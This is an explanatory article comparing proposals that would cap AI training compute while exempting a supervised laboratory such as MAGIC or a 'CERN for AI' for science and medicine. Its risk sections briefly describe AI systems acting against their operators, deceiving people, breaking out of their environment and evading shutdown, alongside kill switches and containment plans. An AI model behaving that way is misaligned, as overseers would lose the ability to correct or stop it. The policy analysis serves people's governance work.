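# Reserving AI models above a compute cap for supervised scientific and medical use

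## Compute caps and the models that would exceed them

A compute cap is a legal ban on training any artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a set amount of computing. Researchers and campaigners proposed several such caps between 2023 and 2025, chiefly because they fear that the most powerful AI systems could escape human control or help people build weapons. The same systems might also speed up drug discovery and basic science, so some supporters of a cap would exempt a licensed, audited or international institution, which could train models above the cap for researchers and doctors to use. As far as public records show, no government enforces such a cap, and both the ban and the exemption remain proposals.

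### What a cap measures

An AI model consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a cluster of specialised chips runs data through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model does its tasks well. Engineers count the arithmetic in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single basic calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare this total to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, the car's speed corresponds to FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures how fast the chips work.

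People write the totals as powers of ten, so 10^24 is a 1 followed by 24 zeros, and 10^25 is ten times as much. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, took about 5×10^26 FLOP and produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost roughly $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

Cap advocates worry about what a model can do, and they use compute as a proxy because nothing better is available before training starts. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit models by capability, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it. Compute tracks capability fairly well, since models tend to improve in a regular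 way as developers give them more data, weights and compute, a pattern researchers call scaling laws. Regulators can also estimate a training run's compute in advance and verify it afterwards, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, and large runs cost so much that a high limit does not affect universities and small firms.

Chip production is also concentrated enough that a government could enforce a cap with the cooperation of a handful of companies. Aguirre (2025), head of the Future of Life Institute, notes in his essay *Keep the Future Human* that a single firm, ASML, makes the machines that etch the relevant chips, and that another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of those chips.

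Compute is still a rough proxy for risk, as Aguirre concedes, because it indicates capability, which in turn only indicates risk. Larger models are also not always better. An Epoch AI analyst quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* believes that OpenAI judged its very large GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, broke the company's pattern of making each generation about a hundred times larger than the last. Better algorithms also let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so serious cap proposals include a way to lower the limit later.

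### Caps and thresholds

Pistillo and colleagues conclude from these weaknesses that a compute figure should be a filter for picking out models that deserve closer scrutiny. Existing law uses compute this way. The European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP as carrying "systemic risk", as Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) explain in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. A company may still train and sell such a model, but takes on duties such as evaluating the model and monitoring incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Unlike these thresholds, which trigger duties, a cap makes the training run itself illegal.

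Reporting thresholds and training caps are easy to confuse because many proposals contain both. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving a single international laboratory a monopoly on advanced AI. It describes a lower threshold that triggers reporting and audits, and a higher one above which governments would prohibit training by default. The only figure it gives, 10^24 FLOP, is for the prohibition.

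Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also cap training at 10^24 FLOP in their draft treaty. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need inspectors' approval and would be monitored. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips would take about a week to reach the lower figure, so a hobbyist would not cross it by accident. Many models already exceed 10^24 FLOP, so the draft sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on any further training of models that predate the treaty.

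Aguirre's cap is a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP. He adds a limit of 10^20 FLOP/s on how fast anyone may run a finished model, because a system that works far faster than people can follow is hard to supervise. He roughly estimates that this speed equals that of 100,000 H100 chips.

| Proposal | Training cap | Other limits and duties | Who could go above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues (MAGIC, 2023) | 10^24 FLOP | Reporting and audits above a lower line, with no figure given | One international laboratory |
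| Scher and colleagues (MIRI, 2025) | 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring from 10^22 FLOP; 10^23 FLOP limit on further training of older models | No standing institution, though the treaty's technical body could allow specific activities, including medical technology |
| Aguirre (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s limit on running; reporting from 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s | Nobody, until an international agreement lifts the cap |

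Institutions exempt from a compute cap can still face a higher one. Scholefield and colleagues describe a draft treaty by Tolga Bilge that would reserve models above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and prohibit everyone, including the laboratory, from exceeding 2.5×10^25 FLOP. Grok 4 used about 20 times as much training compute as even the laboratory would be allowed.

### Where known models fall

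Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2×10^25 FLOP, and training Grok 4 took about 5×10^26. Both exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP, GPT-4 by a factor of 20 and Grok 4 by a factor of 500. Both would be legal under Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, since GPT-4 used one fiftieth of that limit and Grok 4 used half.

The purpose of an exempt institution also depends on the cap. Under a cap of 10^24, only that institution could train new models of the class that the public has used since 2023. Even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, used about four times that much training compute. Such a cap would soon affect scientists, although MIRI's draft would let them keep using older models. Under a cap of 10^27, every model with a public compute estimate would remain legal, and the exempt institution would work only with larger systems. An exemption is much easier to justify under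 the lower cap.

These figures are outsiders' estimates, and some are rough. Epoch AI labels its figure of 1.5×10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 "speculative". It places Claude 3.7 Sonnet between 1.1×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, based on company remarks about the model's cost. In September 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked its forecasters whether anyone would reach 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. The question, *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), noted that developers often keep the exact amounts secret.

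No public estimate of training compute exists for the closed frontier models of 2026. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a successor to Grok 4 would have passed 10^27 within about five months, yet in July 2026 Epoch still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Either growth slowed or companies stopped disclosing enough to show it. Nobody outside the companies can say whether a model above Aguirre's cap already exists, which is a good reason for any cap to start with compulsory reporting.

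### What advocates of tool AI want to keep

Aguirre leaves so much below his cap because he thinks most of the benefit lies there. He wants to stop AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence, and to keep what he calls "Tool AI", systems that may be very capable but carry out tasks under human direction. In the chapter *Engineering the future* he observes that many of the strongest scientific systems are narrow and use far less compute than his cap allows. The standard example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He would give such tools to biologists, chemists and medical researchers, who would still do the research themselves. He also sees room for broader systems, such as "oracles" that answer questions on any subject but take no action of their own.

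His licensing scheme, set out in the appendixes to *Keep the Future Human*, follows the same logic and sorts AI into five tiers by how many of the three properties are strong in a system. A system weak in all three needs no permission. If one is strong, as seems to be the case for AlphaFold, the developer can train freely but may need a safety case (a documented argument that the risk is acceptably low) before release. If two are strong, the developer must register the system before training, then provide a safety case and undergo independent audits before release. If all three are strong, the developer must get a safety and security plan approved before training, and must later guarantee a bounded risk of major harm and build in an unremovable off-switch. The top tier holds any model that also exceeds 10^27 FLOP or 10^20 FLOP/s. Nobody may train or run one until an international agreement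 raises the limit.

A scientific purpose does not lower a system's tier in this scheme, and can raise it. Aguirre thinks an expert AI in virology should probably go in a higher tier than its properties suggest, even if it is narrow and takes no action by itself.

Aguirre admits that his plan would delay cures and calls this "a real cost", though he doesn't estimate the delay. He argues that medical advances are worth little if AI brings on a war or a social collapse, and that waiting forfeits almost nothing because humanity can build the stronger systems once it knows how to do so safely, and nearly everyone will still benefit. The qualification "nearly" weakens his argument, because people who are already ill may not live long enough to benefit. How many would miss out depends on how much more a model above the cap could do for medicine than good tools below it, which Aguirre's essay does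 not settle.

An exemption is an attempt to avoid this drawback. Aguirre doesn't propose one, but in a note he endorses a rival plan, *A Narrow Path*, that would channel all frontier development through one international body. He expects that plan to need more political will than his own. Miotti and Wasil argue in *Taking Control* (2023) that with a global cap on everyone else, a single consortium could study very powerful AI without having to race competitors. Hausenloy and colleagues expect the first products of such a body to be scientific and medical.

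### Five risks and three routes to a benefit

A model inside an exempt institution would be as capable as the ones the law forbids elsewhere, so the exemption has to be checked against the three dangers that a cap addresses. The first is loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they can neither stop nor correct it. Scher and colleagues worry most about this danger, which they think could lead to human extinction. The second is misuse, for instance by someone who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Limiting a model to medical work does not remove this danger, because much of the knowledge that goes into a vaccine is also relevant to making a virus more dangerous. The third is racing, in which developers cut back on safety for fear that a rival will beat them. A single exempt laboratory might end the race, but several of them, or one that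 a single country controls, could restart it.

An exemption also increases two risks compared with a plain ban. The first is theft. Hausenloy and colleagues cite accidental leaks and the interest of malicious actors as reasons for extreme security, and Aguirre warns that once a costly system exists, there will be pressure to use it and a temptation to leak or steal it. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model, and under a cap it would be stronger than any model the victims could lawfully train in response.

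The other concern is concentration of power. Aguirre fears that very powerful AI will put control into the hands of a few companies or governments. Under a cap with an exemption, the law would guarantee the exempt institution's lead regardless of its skill or money, and whoever governed the institution would decide which diseases and whose questions came first.

Scientists can benefit from a model above the cap by querying it themselves, after checks on who they are and what they intend. This arrangement is the most useful for research, because one answer usually prompts the next question, but it also gives a dishonest user the most opportunity for misuse. Alternatively, the institution can keep the model to itself and publish what it finds. Outsiders then can't use the model, but they also have no say in what it works on and must check its results without it.

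The institution could also use its large model to build smaller ones and release those, for example through distillation, which trains a compact model on the large one's output. A small model for reading scans or predicting protein structures might carry little of the larger system's danger. But under Aguirre's accounting rules, a distilled model's training compute includes that of the larger model behind it. A hospital's small diagnostic program would therefore count as above the cap if it were distilled from a model above 10^27 FLOP, and the exemption would have to cover its use in the hospital as well as the larger model's use in the laboratory.

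## MAGIC: one international laboratory with a monopoly

In 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), which would combine a compute cap with a single exempt laboratory. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work.

The MAGIC paper argues for a monopoly because a system's abilities can grow quickly during training, so audits of finished models may come too late. It notes that governments control biological weapons without waiting for somebody to build one first. It proposes that people watch advanced training runs from the start and be able to abort them, and argues that this requires putting all such runs in one place.

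### Thresholds, cloud providers and chips

The MAGIC proposal sets two compute thresholds. The lower "Frontier Threshold" would trigger reporting and audits by a developer's own government. Above the higher "Horizon Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, only MAGIC could train a model.

An earlier set of rules with the same two thresholds would have let anyone train a model above the higher one if a supermajority of an expert board found the safety measures adequate and every participating government agreed. MAGIC gives permission to an institution rather than to individual projects, so a group of hospitals could not apply on its own, even with an excellent safety case.

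To enforce the ban, each member government would order the cloud-computing companies in its territory to block training runs above the limit, and members would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues think this would need no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of the jobs they run. However, this only covers rented chips, because a company or army that owns its data centre does not need a cloud provider's permission.

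For the longer term, the authors therefore propose that members keep a directory of AI chips and refuse to supply chips, chip designs or manufacturing equipment to countries that stay out or break the rules. They cite a 2023 estimate by the researcher Lennart Heim that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could gather enough computing power to train a leading model. They expect that number to rise as chips get cheaper.

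### The site, the staff and the members

MAGIC would be among the most secure facilities on Earth. Its computers would use specialised hardware and be air-gapped, with no physical connection to outside networks. The building would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, protected by guards, cameras and biometric locks. Scientists would work in separate compartments so that few people knew the whole project. They would undergo background checks and continuing "lifestyle monitoring", which at nuclear facilities includes checks on finances and personal connections. They would also sign non-disclosure agreements enforceable by imprisonment, and non-compete clauses barring them from similar AI projects after they left.

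The Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, is a poor example of a large secret being kept, though Hausenloy and colleagues cite it as one. The project hid the atomic bomb from the public, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed design information from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. A laboratory with the world's only above-cap models would attract the same kind of spying. Whether physical isolation would hold is a separate problem, which the containment failures of 2026 made more pressing.

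States would join by treaty. The United States and China might lead, with a first group of supporters, but the founders would have to promise early that every other country could take part. The authors admit that open membership conflicts with security. They would let as many states as possible join the ban but restrict the most advanced research to a small staff, chosen for expertise, security, freedom from conflicts of interest and, as far as possible, a spread of nationalities. Most members would never see inside the laboratory, but would join for the economic benefits and for protection against dangerous AI built elsewhere.

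### Science first, general systems later

MAGIC's researchers would start with models at about GPT-4's level rather than simply train the largest model they could afford. They would look for designs whose workings people can understand and whose abilities have known limits. Their first goal would be a system that matches existing models and is "provably safe". If they succeeded, they would slowly increase its abilities; otherwise, they would stop building and wait for a scientific breakthrough.

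Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to start with narrow systems for particular scientific tasks, extending what AlphaFold did for protein structures. They mention a cure for cancer and longer life as possible early results. MAGIC would move on to powerful general-purpose AI only after these systems had automated research in narrow fields, and only if it judged them safe enough.

This order leaves the most dangerous work until last, but it also weakens the medical case for the exemption. AlphaFold's training used far less than 10^24 FLOP, so a university could build something similar without MAGIC's permission. The MAGIC paper says that narrow systems for work such as medical imaging could continue as before. A laboratory exempt from the cap would bring patients further benefits only if the next advances need very large models, and the plan postpones the most general of these until safety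 research succeeds. If proving safety takes decades, the cap would still apply to everyone else, while the laboratory would produce little that others could not have made.

The safety research itself could also be dangerous. One way to make a system easier to understand is to get the same ability out of a smaller opaque model. Anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest models available and make them much more capable. Under the proposal, MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

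### What a university or hospital researcher would get

A cancer researcher in a member state would receive MAGIC's results after staff had checked that they posed no safety risk. The paper does not promise her any use of the model. She could not ask it a question, run it on her patients' data or rerun an analysis she doubted. Her influence over the choice of research problems would depend on her government's influence in the consortium.

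Results alone can still be very useful. Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute put AlphaFold's predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins in a public database, so biologists can look up a protein without running the program. MAGIC could help many laboratories in the same way when one large calculation answers a question that thousands of people share. It would help much less with a rare disease or a puzzling new experimental result, because the researcher would need to ask several rounds of questions. Any new drug candidate would also need laboratory and clinical tests outside the site, and staff would have to carry the findings back across the air gap before the model could use them.

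The check before release is the main protection against misuse, but Hausenloy and colleagues do not say who would perform it, how long it could take or what a scientist could do about a refusal. These details matter most in virology and other fields where useful results can also help an attacker. Checkers in those fields would risk either withholding useful work or publishing dangerous results that nobody could take back.

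There are two other ways to get access to MAGIC, but neither would let an ordinary scientist use the model. She could apply to join the staff, but she would have to accept the secrecy and non-compete rules. Some versions of MAGIC would also include a "compute bank", a central store of computing power that outsiders could use remotely while its operators monitored what they did. That would help a hospital with a small budget, but it would provide only computing power, not an above-cap model.

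The authors argue that sharing would be fair because information costs almost nothing to copy. They cite TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, as a case where poorer countries gained access to medicines developed in richer ones. But TRIPS also required its members to grant patents on medicines, and developing countries had to fight for the exceptions that let them make or import cheap copies. Low copying costs did not produce fair access under TRIPS, so MAGIC would need explicit rules on who owns a discovery.

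### Agents below the threshold

Hausenloy and colleagues are not very worried about models below the Frontier Threshold, which remain legal for everyone. They write that such models take "supervised actions, not autonomous ones" and that human oversight can largely control them, though they do not deny that people could misuse them.

This was already doubtful in 2023. An AI agent is a model inside a program that feeds each output back in as the next input and lets the model use tools such as a web browser. Within weeks of GPT-4's release, programmers had built agents such as AutoGPT, although these often got stuck. Whether anyone supervises each step depends on how people set up the program, and a limit on training compute does not affect that.

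The falling compute needed to train capable models is better evidence against the claim than the agents that companies sell in 2026. Those agents can write and run code for hours with little supervision, but they do not refute the claim directly, because the leading ones almost certainly run on models above 10^24 FLOP, which MAGIC would have banned. A common estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given ability falls about threefold a year. Over three years that is a factor of 27, so a training run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 might match one of 2.7×10^25 FLOP in late 2023, which is slightly more than GPT-4 took. DeepSeek-R1, which solves problems through long chains of reasoning, used about four times the proposed cap when it appeared in January 2025. At the same rate of progress, a developer could have trained an equivalent model within the cap by about spring 2026.

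These are extrapolations from a rough average, and small models may not have gained as much as large ones. They also leave out improvements developers make after the main training run, and the ability a model gains when its operator uses more computing power on each answer. MAGIC has no equivalent of Aguirre's limit on running a model. A model under the original 10^24 limit could therefore now support a capable agent that nobody watches closely, and the paper's assurance no longer holds even if the legal limit stays the same.

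The MAGIC proposal would lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Each reduction would reserve more of AI for the monopoly and bar universities from training models that they could legally have trained a year earlier. The cap would then hold back medicine more, even if MAGIC's output stayed the same.

### Later versions of the plan

Miotti developed the idea further in *Taking Control*, which he published with Akash Wasil in October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. *Taking Control* keeps the name MAGIC, adds the description "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, and makes the institution a regulator as well as a laboratory. (Some later texts expand the acronym as "Multilateral AGI Consortium".) MAGIC would set and revise the cap, estimate the risks of advanced AI, and certify the national regulators who supervise everyone else.

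The two thresholds have new names and stricter rules. The higher one, again at 10^24 FLOP, is now the "moratorium threshold". Above the lower "danger threshold", a company would have to convince a MAGIC-certified regulator in advance that its system kept the risk of human extinction acceptably low. Reports and audits would no longer be enough. *Taking Control* suggests, for example, proof that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, or that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than $100,000. Miotti and Wasil concede that AI experts do not yet know how to provide such proof. MAGIC faces the same problem, because it needs similar evidence before it can build anything more powerful.

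MAGIC would also develop a "kill switch", a system for detecting a dangerous development, alerting officials and quickly stopping a training run or withdrawing a model from its users. Governments would rehearse shutdowns on real services, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes every few months. Hospitals that relied on a commercial model would need a backup.

Miotti went on to lead the advocacy group ControlAI, which published *A Narrow Path* in 2024. The plan starts with national regulation instead of an international laboratory. In its first phase, meant to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, national regulators would license training runs, computing facilities and applications, and would ban AIs that improve other AIs or can break out of their environment. They could shut down projects, prosecute staff and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets.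 The second phase would add international institutions, including GUARD, a joint project for research on making AI do what people intend. Work on powerful AI that people can control and use to end disease would come mainly in the third phase.

The first paper made the exempt institution the opening step, but *A Narrow Path* moved it to a later one, along with science and medicine. The delay is consistent with the authors' fear of losing control, since a dangerous system cannot escape from a laboratory that does not exist. But it offers patients less, because the 2023 laboratory was supposed to deliver medical results early, whereas *A Narrow Path* limits medicine during the ban to the tools its licensing rules allow.

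### The power of a single laboratory

Whoever directed MAGIC would have the best available help with weapons design, cyberattacks and economic planning, so its monopoly on the most capable AI could extend to much else. In *The Oligarch Control Problem*, a post on his blog dw2, David Wood (2025) warns of a similar danger from the few people who control AI systems close to AGI. He argues that, whether or not they are wicked, each has reason to fear attack or replacement by the others, and that this fear leads them to put their own security before everybody else's welfare. A treaty organisation would have fewer rivals, but factions within it could fear one another in the same way.

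The version in *Taking Control* is the most open to this objection, because it gives MAGIC authority over the boundary of its own monopoly. MAGIC could remove potential competitors by lowering the cap, and it would also decide which regulators were fit to supervise the rest. In discussing this power, the paper mistakenly says that AGI could emerge outside MAGIC if the threshold is too low. That is the danger of a threshold that is too high, since a low one forbids more training and so holds back research.

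Defenders can reply that power over AI is already concentrated. Hausenloy and colleagues describe the alternative as a small group of companies working behind closed doors, while developing countries are exposed to the damage and cannot influence decisions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) adds that private control is historically unusual, since governments were closely involved in nuclear weapons, space exploration and telecommunications. Both points are fair, but they support public control in general. They do not show that there should be only one laboratory or that it should also regulate.

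A simple improvement would be to divide the functions among separate bodies, so that the laboratory no longer sets its own limits. The proposed *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* lists bodies that a treaty could create: a council for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set and monitor standards, a joint research laboratory and a mechanism to settle disputes. Most of MAGIC's safety case would still hold, because preventing a race requires a single authorised developer, but that developer does not have to write the rules.

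MAGIC suggests a different way to spread power, by replacing the single site with a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each choosing its own scientific direction. It cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has called for a network of laboratories in several countries. If one government seized its laboratory, the others would still have comparable systems and people who understood them. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that a variety of approaches would probably speed up research too. However, thieves would have several targets instead of one, and laboratories with different sponsors might start to race each other.

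The technology for linking such sites has improved since 2023. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, reports that data centres in different countries can now work on the same training run, although the newer techniques have not yet been demonstrated. However, pooling does not create more chips, and Europe has only about a tenth of the AI computing power operating in the United States, so an American laboratory in the network could be far stronger than its partners. Shared training would also need fast data links between the sites, which are hard to combine with the strict isolation in the original plan.

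A plan published in 2026 keeps a central organisation but lets its members stop it. The organisation would gather most of the world's advanced computing power in a few remote facilities and develop AI there. A minority of member states, perhaps 30 percent, could vote to switch the computers off remotely. In an extreme case, any state with the capability could also act alone, for example by firing missiles at a facility. The author calls this arrangement multi-sovereign because states can halt the project without the organisation's consent.

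This proposal is a serious answer to the fear of a captured laboratory, and it offers users more than MAGIC does. States could run the organisation's models for approved purposes on monitored computers, so a health ministry might get to use them instead of only receiving a list of findings. Quotas could eventually take population and need into account. But a low voting threshold would let a minority interrupt medical work during an unrelated quarrel, and a missile strike on another country's soil could start a war however far it landed from a city. The power to halt is also little help to a state that thinks the laboratory neglects malaria, because threatening to stop all research does not get the malaria research done.

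### Regulators in China and the politics of a treaty

Any of these laboratories would depend on governments to stop unauthorised training in their own countries. A 2025 critique of *A Narrow Path* concluded that the plan relies on a kind of regulator China does not have. ControlAI wants national regulators to be adequately independent of politicians, but Chinese regulators answer to ministries and the Communist Party, and may face pressure to overlook violations by a successful company. Local officials also have reasons to protect such a company, because their careers benefit from growth and prestige.

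The critique's best evidence comes from China's national clean-air campaign between 2013 and 2017, when local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitors to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing bypassed the local authorities and sent its own inspectors. An AI laboratory with powerful friends might similarly hide a large training run, or train several models below the threshold and merge them into a stronger one.

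The author leaves open the possibility of a treaty with China. China's civil nuclear industry has a good record even though its regulators also lack independence, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency work there alongside the national authorities. A treaty could therefore require competent regulators and outside inspection instead of independence. The author adds that the United States and the leading AI companies may currently be the larger obstacle. MAGIC's rule that members verify one another's enforcement partly provides for outside inspection, but the paper gives no procedure for surprise inspections or for dealing with a powerful member that refuses them.

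Hausenloy and colleagues say they leave aside the political feasibility of the ban and the laws needed to enforce it. They imagine the United States and a few other countries starting with national bans and then turning them into a treaty. Their main precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Industry could replace those chemicals with safer ones, but nobody has yet built the provably safe AI that MAGIC would offer as the substitute.

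*Taking Control* set a timetable under which most major AI powers would have signed a treaty within a year of the November 2023 summit, but they did not. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had already drafted a text that provides for a cap, emergency plans and talks on an enforcement agency, but it does not mention an exempt laboratory. Negotiators would still have had to write the hardest part, which sets out who governs MAGIC, who may see its work and who pays for it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) criticizes most proposals on this scale for staying very general, and appends a plain-English draft treaty for an international project of its own.

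Another option is to agree on the ban now and decide about the laboratory later. Wood considered this choice in a 2024 post. He observed that a complete pause might not last, because better hardware and software would eventually let rogue groups build superintelligence, and that this favoured authorising one carefully chosen team to build it first. He still preferred to begin with a pause, because even a careful team could lose control of what it built and a secure perimeter could fail. He would let a single global body go ahead only if the science of predicting what an AI can do made good progress. In the meantime, he expected less powerful, passive AI to supply the main economic and humanitarian benefits.

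## CERN for AI: a public laboratory without a ban on others

Governments could also build a shared AI laboratory and leave everyone else free to train models of any size. Most people who call for a "CERN for AI" mean this, although Miotti and Wasil used the phrase for MAGIC and its monopoly. Such a laboratory requires nothing from existing companies, so it is much easier to start, and the European Union (EU) has taken some first steps. Its supporters have worked out a budget, a legal form and terms of access in more detail than the MAGIC proposal does. An institution exempt from a compute cap would need all three, although the supporters did not design the laboratory for that purpose.

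### What the proposals borrow from CERN

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, studies the smallest particles of matter at a laboratory on the Swiss-French border near Geneva. Twelve countries founded it by treaty after the Second World War, and it now has about two dozen members. According to the Science|Business commentary *The European Commission is playing with words*, the founders recognised that no European country could rival American or Soviet science alone.

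CERN's members pool their money to build equipment that none of them would pay for alone. The largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, accelerates particles around a 27-kilometre ring and smashes them together. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares colliders to leading AI data centres because both cost more than any university, and more than some countries, can afford. Stable funding matters as much as the total. Member states commit to paying for at least seven years, according to *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025).

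CERN is also unusually open. Its convention commits it to "nuclear research of a pure scientific and fundamental character", as *Towards the European strategy for particle physics* records, and requires it to publish its results and stay out of military work. A CERN scientist invented the World Wide Web in 1989 to help physicists share information, and the laboratory later gave the software away.

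This openness poses little risk to CERN, because a visiting physicist who learns everything about the collider cannot take it home. But a trained AI model's weights fit on a few portable drives, and many companies and armies would like to have them. Companies also build their own AI data centres, while none wants to build a collider. The comparison with CERN therefore works well for sharing costs but much less well for sharing results.

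### One name for several institutions

*A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021) traces the phrase "CERN for AI" to the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. He wanted a well-funded international laboratory where people from many disciplines would do basic AI research and share the results worldwide. Later writers kept the name but proposed quite different institutions.

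Some proposals for a CERN for AI describe little more than a public computing centre. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes one version that would supply computing to any large research project, and another that would apply AI to public goods such as medical research and clean energy. Neither would need an exemption if its users stayed below the cap. A university could book time at such a centre to train a protein model, much as astronomers book time on a telescope.

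Other versions would study the dangers of AI. Frazier, in *Prioritizing International AI Research*, argues that an international body is better placed to do this than national or local ones, and draws lessons from CERN. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" that would have its own computers and get access to models through agreements with the leading companies. Under a strict cap, those companies would have no new frontier models to share, so the project's researchers would have to study old models or get permission to build a new one.

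The most ambitious proposals are for laboratories that build frontier models themselves. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends that "bridge powers" outside the two AI superpowers build such models together to keep their independence and gain more say in how the world governs AI. This would add a competitor to the existing frontier developers. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, instead proposes merging the existing frontier efforts into one highly secure project.

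*Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025), from the American policy institute RAND, sorts the competing visions into five concepts and proposes comparing their value with Porter's five forces, a method from business strategy for judging how profitable an industry is likely to be. The five forces are rivalry among existing firms, the threat of new entrants, the threat of substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers.

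A public laboratory that trained general-purpose frontier models would be in a weak competitive position. It would have much richer rivals, its customers could easily buy from them, and it would depend on the same few chip suppliers. A laboratory that worked on neglected diseases would face less competition. A compute cap would outlaw the frontier laboratory's rivals, new entrants and substitutes above the limit. That would make the laboratory far more valuable to its members but leave its users without an alternative supplier.

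### The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint

The most detailed plan comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels. Its first report, *CERN for AI*, published in 2024 under the group's earlier name, International Center for Future Generations, called for €30–35 billion over three years. In early 2025, Petropoulos and colleagues turned the idea into a blueprint. About €25 billion would go to data centres. The Centre for Future Generations' *EU needs a CERN moment* notes that the total equals a third of the budget of Horizon Europe, the EU's seven-year research programme. Annual spending would be several times CERN's own.

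This would buy enough computing to exceed any of the proposed caps. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that €400 million, the most that the EU allows for one of its existing "AI Factories" (computing centres for start-ups and academics), pays for about 5,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. At that price, €25 billion would buy about 300,000. A cautious assumption is that each chip performs 2.5×10^15 FLOP/s and that training uses 40 percent of that speed. The cluster would then reach MAGIC's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about an hour and Aguirre's cap of 10^27 in under six weeks. A single AI Factory could pass the lower cap in two or three days.

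#### What it would work on

The laboratory would aim to develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and speed up applications that benefit society. At least a quarter of its staff and computing budget would go to basic research, such as working out what happens inside a model or designing models with mathematically guaranteed limits. The rest would go to building large models, applying them and designing hardware, with no guaranteed share for medicine.

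The blueprint's medical projects are sensible but weak arguments for an exemption from the compute cap. One is a dataset of anonymised health records from large numbers of Europeans, which would help researchers study rare diseases and speed up clinical trials. Another is a set of laboratory robots that could prepare blood samples and analyse tissue. A hospital could use the dataset to train a small model as easily as a large one. Petropoulos and colleagues also admit that the dataset overlaps with the European Health Data Space, which the EU is already creating.

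The laboratory would take its working methods from ARPA, the American defence research agency behind the forerunner of the internet. Programme directors would spend three months defending their plans before independent experts, then get money and wide freedom to pursue an ambitious goal for five to seven years. The plan allows for a failure rate of about 90 percent if the successes are important enough. Outside scientists could propose programmes through an open call, so they would have more influence over the research than under MAGIC, where they would have to wait for whatever the staff chose to release.

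#### Legal form and members

The think tank commissioned a legal comparison of six existing types of organisation from The Good Lobby, a Brussels non-profit. The lawyers advised against copying CERN itself, one of the six, because a new treaty organisation would take years to set up. They preferred a Joint Undertaking, a legal body that the EU can create for a research partnership, often with companies, under Article 187 of one of its founding treaties. Such a body can take public and private money, sell products and set its own salaries. The closest example is EuroHPC, which runs Europe's shared supercomputers and started work only ten months after the Commission proposed it.

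EuroHPC also shows the limits of this form. By the time of the EU auditors' report on 2023, it had recruited only 36 staff, which it blamed on a shortage of administrators and the difficulty of finding specialists. Petropoulos and colleagues think EuroHPC partly caused the problem by adopting restrictive hiring rules. An AI laboratory would have to compete for staff with the world's richest companies, so it might struggle to recruit even if it were free to set salaries.

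A board of government representatives would control the laboratory, with votes weighted partly by how much each country paid. It would appoint the director and approve the release of important models, but would stay out of daily decisions. Companies could advise but not vote. Two panels of independent experts would report to the board, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on the safety of building and releasing larger models. The laboratory would therefore not judge the safety of its releases alone, which is an improvement on *Taking Control*, where MAGIC regulates itself.

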